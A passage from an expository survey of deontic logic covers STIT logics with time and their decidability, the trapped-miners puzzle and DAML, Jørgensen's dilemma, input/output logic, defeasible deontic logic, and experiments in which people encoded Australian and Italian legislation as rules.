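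Operators for time can express deadlines. Fp means that p is true at some later moment. If p is "the taxi pays its fine", a taxi whose only duty is to ensure Fp can always put off paying, so Pigozzi and van der Torre say that every obligation to act should come with a deadline. If d is true from noon onwards, "not d until p" means that the taxi pays by noon. Whoever writes the rule must decide separately whether a taxi that misses the deadline still has to pay. A continuing duty has the form Gk, which means that k is true at every later moment. If k is "the taxi keeps to the speed limit", the taxi violates the duty the first time it speeds.

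Meeting a deadline often takes several choices. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to accept an invitation to review a book. If he accepts, he can write the review but will in fact keep putting it off. Horty assigns these values:

| | Writes the review | Does not write it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

If the professor compares whole strategies, the best one is to accept and then write, so he ought to accept. If he compares only his first two choices, accepting leads to a value of 10 or 0 and declining to 4 or 5, so neither dominates and he has no duty either way. Some philosophers, called actualists, think that he ought to decline because he will not write the review. Neither comparison gives this answer, because neither includes what he will actually do later.

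STIT models included time from the start, but the formal language gained operators for it much later. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (Van Berkel, 2023) presents the first complete set of axioms for a STIT logic with operators for both time and duty. In this respect, Edmonds's complaint about time applied to deontic STIT for more than thirty years after Belnap and Perloff's paper.

### What a program can check

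A designer who has written several rules in STIT may want to check that they are consistent, meaning that some model makes them all true. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007), by Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, establishes how hard this is for a language with individual agents but no operators for time or duty. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. With two or more, it is NEXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas.

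Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that when the language also describes what groups see to, and there are three or more agents, no program can determine for every formula whether it is valid. Their proof uses operators such as "everybody except agent i sees to it that p", which means that p holds whatever i does. These operators can express everything in the modal logic S5ⁿ, which logicians already knew to be undecidable for three or more dimensions. Herzig and Schwarzentruber also prove that no finite list of axioms, with the usual rules of inference, yields all the valid formulas.

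Restricting the language can make consistency easier to check, but only up to a point. Schwarzentruber and Semmling, in *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, study two small fragments. One allows "not" in front of statements about what a group can do, and the other allows it in front of statements about what a group sees to. Checking consistency is NP-complete in each fragment when the number of agents is fixed, but undecidable in a fragment that allows both kinds of negation.

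For individual agents, by contrast, van Berkel reports that Murakami proved Horty's dominance logic decidable. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a proof-search procedure for such logics that always stops. Undecidability matters less to a designer who already has a finite model, such as the table for the one-lane road, because a program can check any formula in it by going through the histories. But designers have no general method for finding out whether a set of rules for groups could ever work together.

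### Ten miners and two shafts

In the trapped miners puzzle, the right action also depends on what the rescuers know. The table shows how many miners each choice saves, with an average that treats the two shafts as equally likely.

| Choice | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

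In Horty's theory, if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, although they have no way of knowing this. The miners are in A on every remaining history, so blocking A dominates the other choices. This differs from the usual answer, that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. A modeller could instead treat the miners' position as if another agent were still choosing it. Then no choice dominates another, and the rescuers have no duty to block A, to block B or to block neither.

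The first result fits the objective "ought", which ignores what the agent knows. Spencer (2021), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, notes that the objective "ought" can diverge widely from the subjective one. The rescuers subjectively ought to block neither shaft, even though they know that this is objectively wrong because blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML), which does give the expected answer. DAML extends a logic of how actions change what agents know. It gives each world a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, it averages these numbers over the worlds that could result and that the agent considers possible. An agent ought to perform an action under condition φ if φ is true after the action and no other available action has a higher average. Blocking neither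 shaft has the highest average, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

Cignarale describes this as taking both desirability and likelihood into account, but all the worlds an agent considers possible have equal weight. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities for future work. If the miners were 95% likely to be in A, blocking A would save 9.5 on average and would be the better choice. In DAML, a modeller could represent this likelihood only awkwardly, for example by including nineteen copies of each A-world for every B-world.

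### What the DAML paper proves

The paper's main theorems are about the logic itself. Cignarale proves that the axioms are sound (they yield only valid formulas) and complete (they yield all of them). The proof translates every formula with the new ought-operator into one without it, using extra symbols that mean "this action has the highest average".

However, one of the printed axioms is wrong. It implies that if an agent can perform an action, the agent ought to perform it under exactly one of the conditions φ and "not φ". By this axiom, the rescuers ought to block A under one of the two conditions. But blocking A does not have the highest average, so they have no duty to block it under either. The soundness theorem therefore fails for the axioms as printed. The error is probably a slip, since adding the symbol for "highest average" to the axiom's right-hand side corrects it.

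The miners are only an illustration, and the logic captures only half of the puzzle. The other half is that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. The logic does not yield this, because the condition does not change which worlds enter the average. It can express a different statement that is a reasonable substitute, which is that the rescuers ought to block A once they have learned that the miners are there.

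In the paper's other example, Alice, who works in a hospital, is about to treat a patient with one of two drugs. The first never works if the patient has an allergy and almost always works otherwise. The second works 40% of the time. Alice doesn't know that the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an average of 50 for her and she ought to give it. If her colleague Bethany, who knows about the allergy, tells her, the first drug's average falls to 0 and Alice ought to give the second.

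Cignarale derives a formula under which Bethany ought to inform Alice, but this duty comes from the formula's condition rather than from the values. Before Alice chooses a drug, Bethany's average is 20 whether she speaks or stays silent, so both options count as best. Only informing satisfies the formula, because the condition includes "Alice knows about the allergy", which silence cannot bring about. With a trivial condition, Bethany would have a duty to inform Alice and also a duty to do nothing.

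### How many logics a reader has to learn

Each of these systems separates things that SDL conflates. But Bartha wrote in 2002 that attempts to solve the paradoxes had produced an "almost bewildering proliferation" of deontic logics, which some joked amounted to "at least one per deontic logician", and that new ones met with scepticism and fatigue. STIT alone has several operators for "sees to it that" and separate ones for what ought to be, what an agent ought to do, and what an agent ought to do given what the others did. Van Berkel distinguishes ten readings of "ought implies can".

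These systems also imply different obligations. If the miners are in shaft A, Horty's theory implies that the rescuers ought to block it, while DAML implies that they ought to block neither shaft. Two researchers who both write "the agent ought to" in symbols may therefore give a rescue robot conflicting instructions.

Logicians can reduce the number of systems by translating one into another. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms*, embed three logics of interacting agents, including STIT without time, in a single modal logic. This helps specialists see how the systems are related, but people who want to read papers in all three notations must still learn each one, and the new logic adds a fourth.

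A reader can also get much of the benefit without the notation. The bet, the miners and Professor Procrastinate each need only a few numbers and a clear question about what to compare. The formal language is harder to replace for proving that something cannot be done. *An impossibility result on methodological individualism* tests the view that any social phenomenon can ultimately be explained by the actions and interactions of individuals. It proves that in an established deontic logic of individual agents, which covers their actions, omissions, abilities and obligations, no formula means that a group is performing a permissible group action. A richer language for individuals might still express this. Nobody could have proved even this limited result about "individuals" and "groups" in ordinary English, because the proof depends on knowing exactly which formulas the language contains.

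## Logics that start from rules instead of ideal worlds

The logics described so far treat "the taxi ought to keep to the speed limit" as true or false at a world or on a history. That suits a passenger reporting what the law requires. It suits the city council less well, because the council isn't describing anything when it enacts the limit. People can obey, break or repeal a speed limit, but it makes little sense to call the limit true or false.

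### Jørgensen's dilemma

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen turned this observation into a problem for logic in 1937. Logicians usually say that a conclusion follows from premises when it must be true if they are true. If norms are neither true nor false, no norm can follow from another in this sense. Yet people draw conclusions from norms every day. Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, gives the example that smoking is forbidden in a building and Chuck Norris is in the building, so he is not allowed to smoke. Jørgensen's dilemma is that logicians must either give up the logic of such arguments or define "follows from" without mentioning truth.

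A common reply is to separate norms from statements about norms. A parking attendant who tells a driver "Parking here is forbidden" issues a norm, while a passer-by who says the same words to be helpful makes a report, which is false if the street has no such rule. On this view, Ok is a report about the norms in force, and ordinary logic applies to it. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* asks whether a logic of such reports would be a mere "ersatz theory" and concludes that it is enough to explain how people reason from commands. It adds that for almost all of the field's first fifty years, deontic logicians were unsure whether they were studying norms or statements about norms.

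Von Wright changed his mind several times about whether a logic of norms is possible. In *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities*, Žarnić repeats the philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's division of von Wright's work into four phases. In the 1950s von Wright mostly ignored the question. In his book *Norm and Action* he distinguished a logic of norms from a logic of statements about norms. Later he decided that a logic of norms was impossible. In his last phase he described deontic logic as a study of the conditions that rational norm-giving has to satisfy. In *Is There a Logic of Norms?* (1991) he again answered yes, because people can judge norms by their rationality, but the resulting logic was much more restricted than the classical systems. He eventually thought he had returned to where he started, but he still considered the work worthwhile.

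In this last phase, axiom D is a standard for legislators rather than a logical truth. If a council requires taxis to use the bus lane and also forbids them from using it, it has made a bad set of rules, but both rules are in force. Žarnić proves that every theorem of SDL can be read this way, as describing an ideal set of norms. Even a code that permits everything and requires nothing meets this ideal.

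The logician David Makinson thought most of his colleagues worked as if nobody had ever distinguished norms from statements. *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Hansen, 2008) quotes his complaint that they apply "and" and "not" to norms and "blithely assign truth values to norms in possible worlds". He called it a fundamental problem to rebuild deontic logic without treating norms as statements.

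Van der Torre and Hansen start from a set of commands and count Op as true when the contents of the commands together imply p. If the commands are consistent, the logic of O is exactly SDL. So someone who denies that norms have truth values can still use SDL, as long as the norms are unconditional and don't conflict. Agents mostly face conditional or conflicting norms, which are harder to handle.

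Goranko wrote in 2020 that the question of whether and how formal logic applies to reasoning about norms is "not definitively resolved yet". He accepts the argument about Chuck Norris as correct. He thinks logicians have had trouble with such arguments because they mix facts, actions and norms in one kind of formula. In the language he proposes, a norm N has no truth value, but InForce(N), meaning "N is in force", does.

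### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, also keeps norms apart from statements. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) write a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires when a holds. A pair is not a formula, so it has no negation or truth value. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic to a "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts before they go into the norms and unpacks the duties that come out.

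Suppose a city has three norms for taxis. A taxi that has hit a car must stop, a taxi that has hit a bicycle must stop, and a taxi that stops must switch on its hazard lights. Let c stand for "the taxi has hit a car", b for "the taxi has hit a bicycle", s for "the taxi stops" and h for "the taxi switches on its hazard lights". The code G then consists of (c, s), (b, s) and (s, h). If the only fact is c, the simplest output operation has three steps:

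1. Collect everything that follows from the facts in ordinary logic. This includes c itself and weaker statements such as c ∨ b.
2. Find the norms whose conditions are in that collection, and gather what they require. Only (c, s) qualifies, because neither b nor s follows from c. The result is s.
3. Add everything that follows from what step 2 gathered. The output is s and its logical consequences.

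In symbols, out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where A is the set of facts, Cn adds all logical consequences, and G(...) collects the duties from the norms that apply. Nothing requires the taxi to have hit a car, even though c is one of the facts, whereas dyadic deontic logic always makes O(c | c) true. However, step 3 keeps Ross's inference valid.

Suppose the taxi's sensors show that it has hit either a car or a bicycle, but not which. The only fact is c ∨ b. Neither c nor b follows from it, so no norm applies, and out₁ yields no duty to stop. Makinson and van der Torre therefore define stronger operations. One allows reasoning by cases. It computes the output for every complete way of filling in the missing facts and keeps what all the cases share. Another feeds duties back in as if they were facts, until nothing new comes out.

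| Operation | What it allows | Duties if the fact is c | Duties if the fact is c ∨ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| out₁ | neither addition | stop | none |
| out₂ | reasoning by cases | stop | stop |
| out₃ | feeding duties back in | stop, hazard lights | none |
| out₄ | both additions | stop, hazard lights | stop, hazard lights |

Each operation also has a short list of rules for deriving new pairs from old ones. *Input/output logic* (Parent, van der Torre and Sun, 2015) presents these rules, along with theorems showing that the two methods agree. For example, reasoning by cases corresponds to the rule that (a, x) and (b, x) yield (a ∨ b, x). With this rule, the pair (c ∨ b, s) follows from the city's first two norms. Adding this pair to the code would change nothing under out₂ and out₄, which already yield the duty to stop. This gives "follows from" a meaning for norms that doesn't depend on truth,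 as Jørgensen's dilemma requires, but it doesn't settle which of the four operations is right.

### Treating duties as if agents had fulfilled them

Suppose the taxi hits a car and drives on. Under out₃ it has a duty to switch on its hazard lights, although the third norm is about taxis that stop. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians disagree about such results. Some say a norm does not apply until its condition is actually true, while others say the taxi plainly ought to stop and switch on its lights.

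Two of Makinson's examples suggest that whether to feed a duty back in as input depends on the case. In the first, a publisher requires 12-point type if the text area is 25 by 15 cm, and a 10-point reference list if the text is in 12-point type. An author whose text area is 25 by 15 cm can conclude at once that the reference list should be in 10-point type. In the second, which Makinson credits to Sven Ove Hansson, John owes Peter $1,000 and ought to pay it, and if he pays, Peter ought to write a receipt. Feeding John's duty back in would oblige Peter to write a receipt for money he has not received. Makinson points out that the author is responsible for both duties and can fulfil them together, whereas the debt involves two people and a lapse of time. The pairs record neither the person nor the time, so a designer who uses out₃ for several agents has to add this information.

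Combining both additions causes a further problem, which van der Torre and Hansen call "ghostly contraposition". Suppose a taxi with a passenger must lock its doors, and a taxi without one must show a light to say that it is free. We know only that the light is off. Under out₄ it follows that the taxi must lock its doors. If the taxi is empty, the light ought to be on. Treating this duty as a fact contradicts the light being off, so the empty case is ruled out and only the case with a passenger remains. But the taxi may well be empty, and the driver may have failed to switch on the light. Van der Torre and Hansen conclude that logicians who want to avoid such results seem to have to choose between reasoning by cases and reusing duties.

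### One norm or two

Handling violations requires another adjustment. Makinson and van der Torre use a version of the holiday cottage example in which there must be neither a fence nor a dog, but if there is a dog, there must be both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the basic operations yield a duty to have a fence and a duty not to have one. Makinson and van der Torre therefore set aside just enough norms to make the remaining output consistent with the facts. In this example, they set aside the first norm, which leaves the duties to put up a fence and a sign. The same method works for Chisholm's Jones, who is left with the duty not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

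However, the result depends on how the rules are divided. If the first norm is split into "no fence" and "no dog", only "no dog" contradicts the facts. "No fence" remains but conflicts with the rule that a dog requires a fence, so there are two ways to restore consistency. One keeps only the ban on fences, and the other keeps the duties to have a fence and a sign. A cautious reader who accepts only what follows in both cases can no longer conclude that the owner must put up a sign.

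Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this dependence is "a virtue, or a vice". They consider splitting every such norm automatically, but say this "looks suspiciously like hacking". In SDL the question does not arise, because O(p ∧ q) is equivalent to Op ∧ Oq. Sometimes the choice matters, since a landlord may or may not want the ban on fences to lapse once a tenant has a dog. Most people who write "neither a fence nor a dog" have probably not thought about this, but the logic still gives their rule one of the two meanings.

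### Asparagus and other exceptions

Someone who acts on an exception to a rule does nothing wrong, unlike someone who violates the rule. In Goranko's example, Tommy is 16, so he may not drive. Another rule lets him practise with a licensed driver beside him, but he has just had two beers, so he may not drive even then. Each addition reverses the previous conclusion, whereas in SDL and the other classical systems, adding premises never removes a conclusion.

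The philosopher John Horty found that exceptions cause trouble for ranked worlds too. His example is three rules of etiquette: don't eat with your fingers, put your napkin on your lap, and eat asparagus with your fingers. A guest served asparagus should ignore the first rule but still follow the second. In dyadic deontic logic, the first rule means that nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds of all, and the third means that everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus. The best worlds of all therefore contain no asparagus, which oddly implies that there ought to be none at dinner. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

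English uses "if" both for exceptions and for contrary-to-duty obligations. Parent tells them apart with a test that Tan and van der Torre proposed in 1995, which is whether an agent in the special case could still obey the general rule. A guest served asparagus could still use a fork, so the rule for asparagus can be an exception to the general rule against eating with fingers. But nobody can obey the ban on murder while murdering Jones, so "If you murder him, do it gently" is a contrary-to-duty obligation and the ban still applies.

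### Argument, counterargument and rebuttal

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) handles exceptions by letting rules compete. It has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. For example, a photocopy is a copy.
- A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, supports a conclusion that a counterargument may defeat. For example, a customer who places an order ought to pay.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a defeater that releases premium customers with special orders from a seven-day deadline without setting another.

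A superiority relation specifies which of two conflicting rules is stronger. Australian copyright law provides an example. The owner of the copyright in a book has the exclusive right to reproduce it, but fair dealing for research or study does not infringe that right. A simple version in DDL is:

- r1: in copyright, no licence ⇒ O(¬copy)
- r2: fair dealing for research ⇒ P(copy)
- r2 > r1, meaning that r2 is stronger

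Suppose a student copies one chapter of a book for her thesis without a licence, and that this counts as fair dealing. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, describe a general procedure for such cases. To find out whether she has a duty not to copy the chapter, it goes like this:

1. Argue. The book is in copyright and she has no licence, so r1 applies and supports the duty.
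2. Counter. Look for rules with a conflicting conclusion. There is one, r2, which supports a permission to copy.
3. Rebut. The duty stands only if r2 doesn't apply, or if it is weaker than some rule that applies and supports the duty. But r2 does apply, and it is stronger than r1. So the duty does not follow.

The procedure gives the opposite result for P(copy). Here r2 is the argument and r1 is the counterargument. Because r1 is weaker, the student may copy the chapter. If she copies the whole book to sell it, r2 does not apply, and the duty not to copy follows from r1.

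The procedure makes it easy to see why a conclusion holds and which fact would change it. But it assumes that the student's copying is fair, which the parties to a copyright dispute are likely to argue about. Before r2 can apply, somebody has to decide whether the copying is fair by weighing the five matters listed in the Copyright Act. A later section describes an experiment in which legally trained people encoded parts of this Act in DDL.

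Permissions need rules of their own. Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If a programmer wrote the exception as an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn. They also distinguish strong permission, which a rule grants explicitly, from weak permission, which exists only because no ban follows from the rules, whereas SDL uses the same operator, P, for both.

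DDL is also fast. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time their version needs grows in proportion to the size of the rule set, whereas some logics of group agency are undecidable. DDL is fast partly because its rules are simple. Each rule's conclusion is a single duty or permission, or an ordered list of them, so a programmer cannot directly write the depot's rule that a robot must return the battery or pay, O(r ∨ p).

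### Chains of second-best duties

The closest equivalent is the chain r ⊗ p, which means that the robot ought to return the battery and, if it doesn't, ought to pay. Unlike O(r ∨ p), the chain ranks paying below returning the battery.

Governatori and colleagues use chains for contracts. For example, a customer has to pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay with 5% interest, or else with 10%. If these are three separate rules, a customer who ends up paying with 10% interest has violated two of them. If they form one chain, the customer has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. Governatori and colleagues think lawyers would see it this way.

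They represent an Australian statute in the same way. The statute forbids anyone to engage in credit activities without a licence, with a penalty of 2,000 civil penalty units. The chain is O(¬credit activity) followed by the penalty. On the same reading, an unlicensed lender that pays the penalty has complied with the statute to a lower degree. That is hard to accept, especially since the statute also allows up to two years in prison, which the formula leaves out. A late-payment clause may really offer the customer a choice, but the ban on unlicensed lending does not, and the chain has the same form for both.

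### Duties that clash

Governatori and colleagues also imagine a park with two rules. Vehicles must not enter, and in an emergency a vehicle must enter. Nobody has specified which rule is stronger. For an ambulance on an emergency call, the logics give different results:

| Logic | Duties of the ambulance |
|---|---|
| SDL | a contradiction, from which everything follows |
| Input/output logic with the consistency requirement | two alternative outputs, one with a duty to enter and one with a duty to stay out |
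| DDL | no duty to enter and no duty to stay out |

The result in DDL is safe for a program because one clash does not affect the other rules. But it may matter whether the ambulance is permitted to enter, for example if another rule gives vehicles with permission the right of way. Governatori and Mullins consider whether entering and staying out are both permissible, neither is, or the rules leave a gap. They choose the first answer, partly because a judge normally has to decide. A philosopher who believes in real moral dilemmas would object that the ambulance will break a rule whatever it does, and that calling both options permissible hides this.

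Governatori and Mullins treat indirect clashes differently, and cite a court case in support. A company had contracts for two jobs and planned to use two ships, the *Super Servant 1* and the *Super Servant 2*. The *Super Servant 2* sank, and the company could not do both jobs with the other ship. It dropped one job, and the court ordered it to pay damages. They conclude that both duties should stand, each in a chain with a duty to pay damages.

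This works as long as the programmer writes the duties as "perform contract 1" and "perform contract 2". If they are instead written as "use the *Super Servant 1* for contract 1" and "do not use the *Super Servant 1* for contract 1", they clash directly. Without a priority between them, neither the duties nor the damages follow. As with the fence and the dog, two descriptions of the same obligations lead to different results.

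Designers of multi-agent systems also need to find clashes between norms before they cause trouble. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, surveys methods for doing this. Some check the norms before the system starts and others while it runs. Finding an indirect clash requires information about the domain, such as the fact that one ship cannot do two jobs at once. All the detection methods in the survey compare norms two at a time, so they would miss a clash among three bookings if a taxi had enough charge for any two of them but not for all three.

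### One language or several

Parent divides logics of conditional obligation into two families. One ranks possible worlds, and the other, which includes input/output logic, works from explicit norms. He thinks the first handles violations better and the second handles exceptions better, and that combining their strengths is still a central challenge.

His own proposal keeps the worlds but ranks them twice, by how ideal they are and by how normal. In the ideality ranking, a world does not count as violating a general duty if the agent complies with a more specific duty that overrides it. A dinner where guests eat asparagus with their fingers then ranks as high as one where there is no asparagus and nobody eats with their fingers, so asparagus is no longer forbidden. He also proves that the part of his logic about duties translates faithfully into input/output logic with the consistency requirement.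 This is evidence that the two families can share more than notation, at least for this pair of systems.

The number of systems keeps growing. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) presents another one for exceptions, violations and sanctions. One of its examples is Euthyphro's dilemma, in which somebody ought to prosecute their father for murder and ought not to dishonour him, but cannot prosecute him without dishonouring him. Governatori and Mullins do not commit to any one version of DDL, because existing versions differ on questions such as whether clashing duties yield permissions. Santos and colleagues find no consensus among researchers on multi-agent systems even about what a norm should contain. Only some include the agent's role, the period when the norm applies or the sanction.

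"Deontic logic" therefore now refers to a family of languages that share the symbols O, P and F, test cases such as Chisholm's, and SDL as a common point of comparison. Some, such as out₁ and out₃, suit different jobs, while others are competing treatments of the same case. Two designers who exchange the park's rules as formulas can agree on every symbol and still build ambulances that behave differently at the gate, unless they also agree on which logic to apply and which rule is stronger.

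## Experiments on whether people formalise norms alike and can read the result

Edmonds said that whether a formal system helps people communicate is an empirical matter, but he offered only his impression of one workshop. Several later experiments provide some evidence. People can communicate a norm through a formula only if the writer chooses one that fits the norm and the reader works out what it requires. The experiments on writing norms have used defeasible deontic logic (DDL). Those on reading have mostly used temporal logic, a relative of deontic logic with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" instead of O and P.

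### Three people encode one Act

"Rules as Code" is an approach in which people rewrite legislation as code so that a computer can apply it. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, write that people used to regard this largely as literal translation, and that researchers now question the value of a literal approach. If the work were literal translation, competent people working separately should produce much the same code.

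In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) compared how three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in DDL. In the first week, each independently encoded four sections that allow fair dealing for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours together agreeing on a list of basic terms. Then each independently encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers, which works have it and what infringes it. They had up to 7.5 hours for each week's encoding.

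A basic term, or "atom", stands for a statement that the code treats as a single unit, such as "the purpose is research or study". A program compared the coders in pairs by dividing the number of terms the two shared by the average number they had written, which gives the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. For example, if one coder wrote 60 terms, another wrote 40 and they had 10 in common, the similarity would be 10/50, or 20%. The program compared whole rules in the same way. It matched strings of characters, so two coders who gave the same thing different names counted as disagreeing.

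The researchers therefore repeated the comparison after cleaning the code by hand. They made capitalisation consistent, removed words such as "the", put verbs in the present tense and repaired some rules that the software could not run.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Whole rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
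| Whole rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the disagreement in the first week was only about names, since cleaning the terms raised their similarity from about 4% to 40%. Agreement rose in the second week partly because all three coders had the same list to copy from. Witt and colleagues also changed the provisions between the weeks so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text. The new provisions may have been easier to encode alike, and nobody encoded them without the list for comparison. The researchers warn that the two weeks are not directly comparable and that three coders are too few for general conclusions.

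The figures for whole rules are less encouraging for a common language. Two coders shared fewer than two in five rules, even with an agreed vocabulary and consistent spelling.

### Differences of style and differences of law

Two sets of rules can look different but have the same effect. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two rules with the same conclusion. But some differences that look stylistic affect the result.

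Section 31(1)(c) of the Act is about renting out sound recordings of literary, musical and dramatic works. It gives the copyright owner an exclusive right to do so, but excludes computer programs, which otherwise count as literary works. With shorter names for the terms, Participant 1 wrote one rule:

- copyright work, not a computer program ⇒ exclusive rental right

Participant 2 wrote a general rule and an exception:

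- r1: work of the listed kind ⇒ exclusive rental right
- r2: computer program ⇒ no exclusive rental right
- r2 > r1

Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound and consider the single rule more straightforward. But in DDL a rule applies only when all its conditions follow from the facts and the other rules. If the remaining conditions hold, the two versions therefore give different results in two of three cases:

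| What the facts include | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The work is not a computer program | exclusive right | exclusive right |
| The work is a computer program | no conclusion | no exclusive right |
| Nothing about computer programs | no conclusion | exclusive right |

The last row could matter in a dispute, because it depends on who has to show that the work is or is not a program. The words "other than a computer program" don't settle this, and the coders may not have realised they were choosing an answer.

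Other differences were about the law itself. Section 40 allows fair dealing for "research or study". Participant 1 used one term for both purposes, while Participant 3 used eight narrower terms that separated a course of research from a course of study. An Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so Witt and colleagues think the single term risks departing from the law. The participants were told to encode only the sections, not the case law. The researchers could reconcile the two versions by adding a rule that each narrow term implies the broad one.

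Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a dealing is fair. Participants 2 and 3 wrote these as obligations. Participant 1 left out the operator O, so that version amounts to a prediction that anyone who decides whether a dealing is fair will consider these matters. If an official ignored one of them, the other two versions could record a violation, but Participant 1's could not, because it contains no obligation. Jones and Sergot recommended deontic logic for such cases, but a legally trained person using a language with a symbol for obligation still left it out.

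Of the printed versions, only Participant 2's includes a duty to consider how substantial the copied part is. Participant 3 also lists five duties, but only by splitting "purpose and character" in two. The other coders may have covered substantiality in a separate rule, since it is relevant only when somebody copies part of a work.

Careful coding could not solve every problem. The coders marked vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work" with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. Only the courts can settle what the Act means, and Australian courts do not give advice before there is a case to decide.

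The experiment does not show that DDL caused the disagreements. The three may already have understood the Act differently, and code makes such differences easier to find because a program can list every rule on which two people differ. To find out whether DDL increases or reduces disagreement, the researchers would have needed another group to restate the same sections in plain English.

### A fixed method for choosing terms

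*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi, 2025) tried to increase agreement between coders by giving them a method for building terms. The coder finds the subject, predicate, object and any qualifier in a clause and joins them in one of five set patterns. For example, "Copyright subsists in the work" becomes Copyright_Subsist_Work. The coder then identifies obligations and permissions, puts the provision into "if ... then" form and writes it in Defeasible Deontic Logic (DDL).

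The researchers trained eight law students in Dhaka and divided them at random into two groups of four. Each group first encoded sections 31, 32 and 36 of the same Australian Act while the researchers monitored them, then encoded the four fair dealing sections and section 46 on its own. The researchers compared the two groups' encodings as written, and again after matching terms and rules that looked different but had the same meaning.

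| Similarity between the two groups | Monitored | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 88.9% | 46.83% |
| Whole rules, as written | 86.7% | 18.05% |
| Terms, matched by meaning | 97.53% | 58.22% |
| Whole rules, matched by meaning | 97.33% | 37.5% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues conclude that the method drastically increases agreement. They base this on a comparison with the Australian experiment, in which people who worked without the method or an agreed list shared 4.27% of their terms and none of their rules. But those people worked alone, while the students worked in groups of four and could correct one another. The adjusted figures are even harder to compare, because Witt and colleagues mostly tidied up spelling and syntax, whereas Bhuiyan and colleagues also matched different terms by their meaning, which is bound to raise scores.

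The students' results suggest that supervision mattered a lot. When the researchers stopped monitoring them, agreement on whole rules as written fell from 86.7% to 18.05%, though the sections also changed. The researchers noted that some students misunderstood the structure of the provisions and that none was a native English speaker. The Australians were native speakers and had encoded legislation before.

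The method also leaves coders some choice. Bhuiyan and colleagues show that "the author was a qualified person" can become either Author_Was_Qualified_Person or Qualified_Person_Author, depending on the pattern.

Neither experiment had an authoritative encoding to compare results with, so both measured agreement rather than accuracy. The difference matters in one of Bhuiyan and colleagues' examples. Section 31 begins by defining copyright as certain exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears". This standard phrase in legal definitions means that the word may have another sense elsewhere in the Act. But the sample code contains a rule that no copyright exists in the work if the contrary intention appears. Coders who followed this example would agree with one another but would probably all be wrong.

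### Two hours a page

In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to encode legal texts in DDL. They taught the basics of DDL to 23 jurists and seven other people, and kept the 14 who could correctly encode a trial text and a trial case. Each then encoded seven extracts of 673 to 2,344 characters from Italian criminal and private law.

Participants took about four seconds per character on average to encode the text, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. A page would take 54 minutes at the fastest rate and just under three hours at the slowest. (The paper prints 3 hours 57 minutes for the slowest, but its rate of 5.91 seconds per character gives 2 hours 57 minutes.) Bhuiyan and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that a proficient coder manages four or five pages a day, which is consistent with the average. People who rated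 their own legal expertise highly were only slightly faster. Cristani and colleagues use the average to estimate that encoding the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours. Finding, encoding and testing example cases would bring the total to 2,813 hours, or nearly two years' work for one person.

The participants also encoded short stories about people who might have broken the law. A second team ran the laws and the stories through a program that reasons in DDL. About 6% of the encoded stories contained errors, and Cristani and colleagues describe legal coding as "a reliable process". The error rate would probably be higher in ordinary work, because they had kept only people who had already succeeded and let them correct one another's encodings of the laws before the test. They acknowledge that the rate would rise if different people encoded the laws and the stories.

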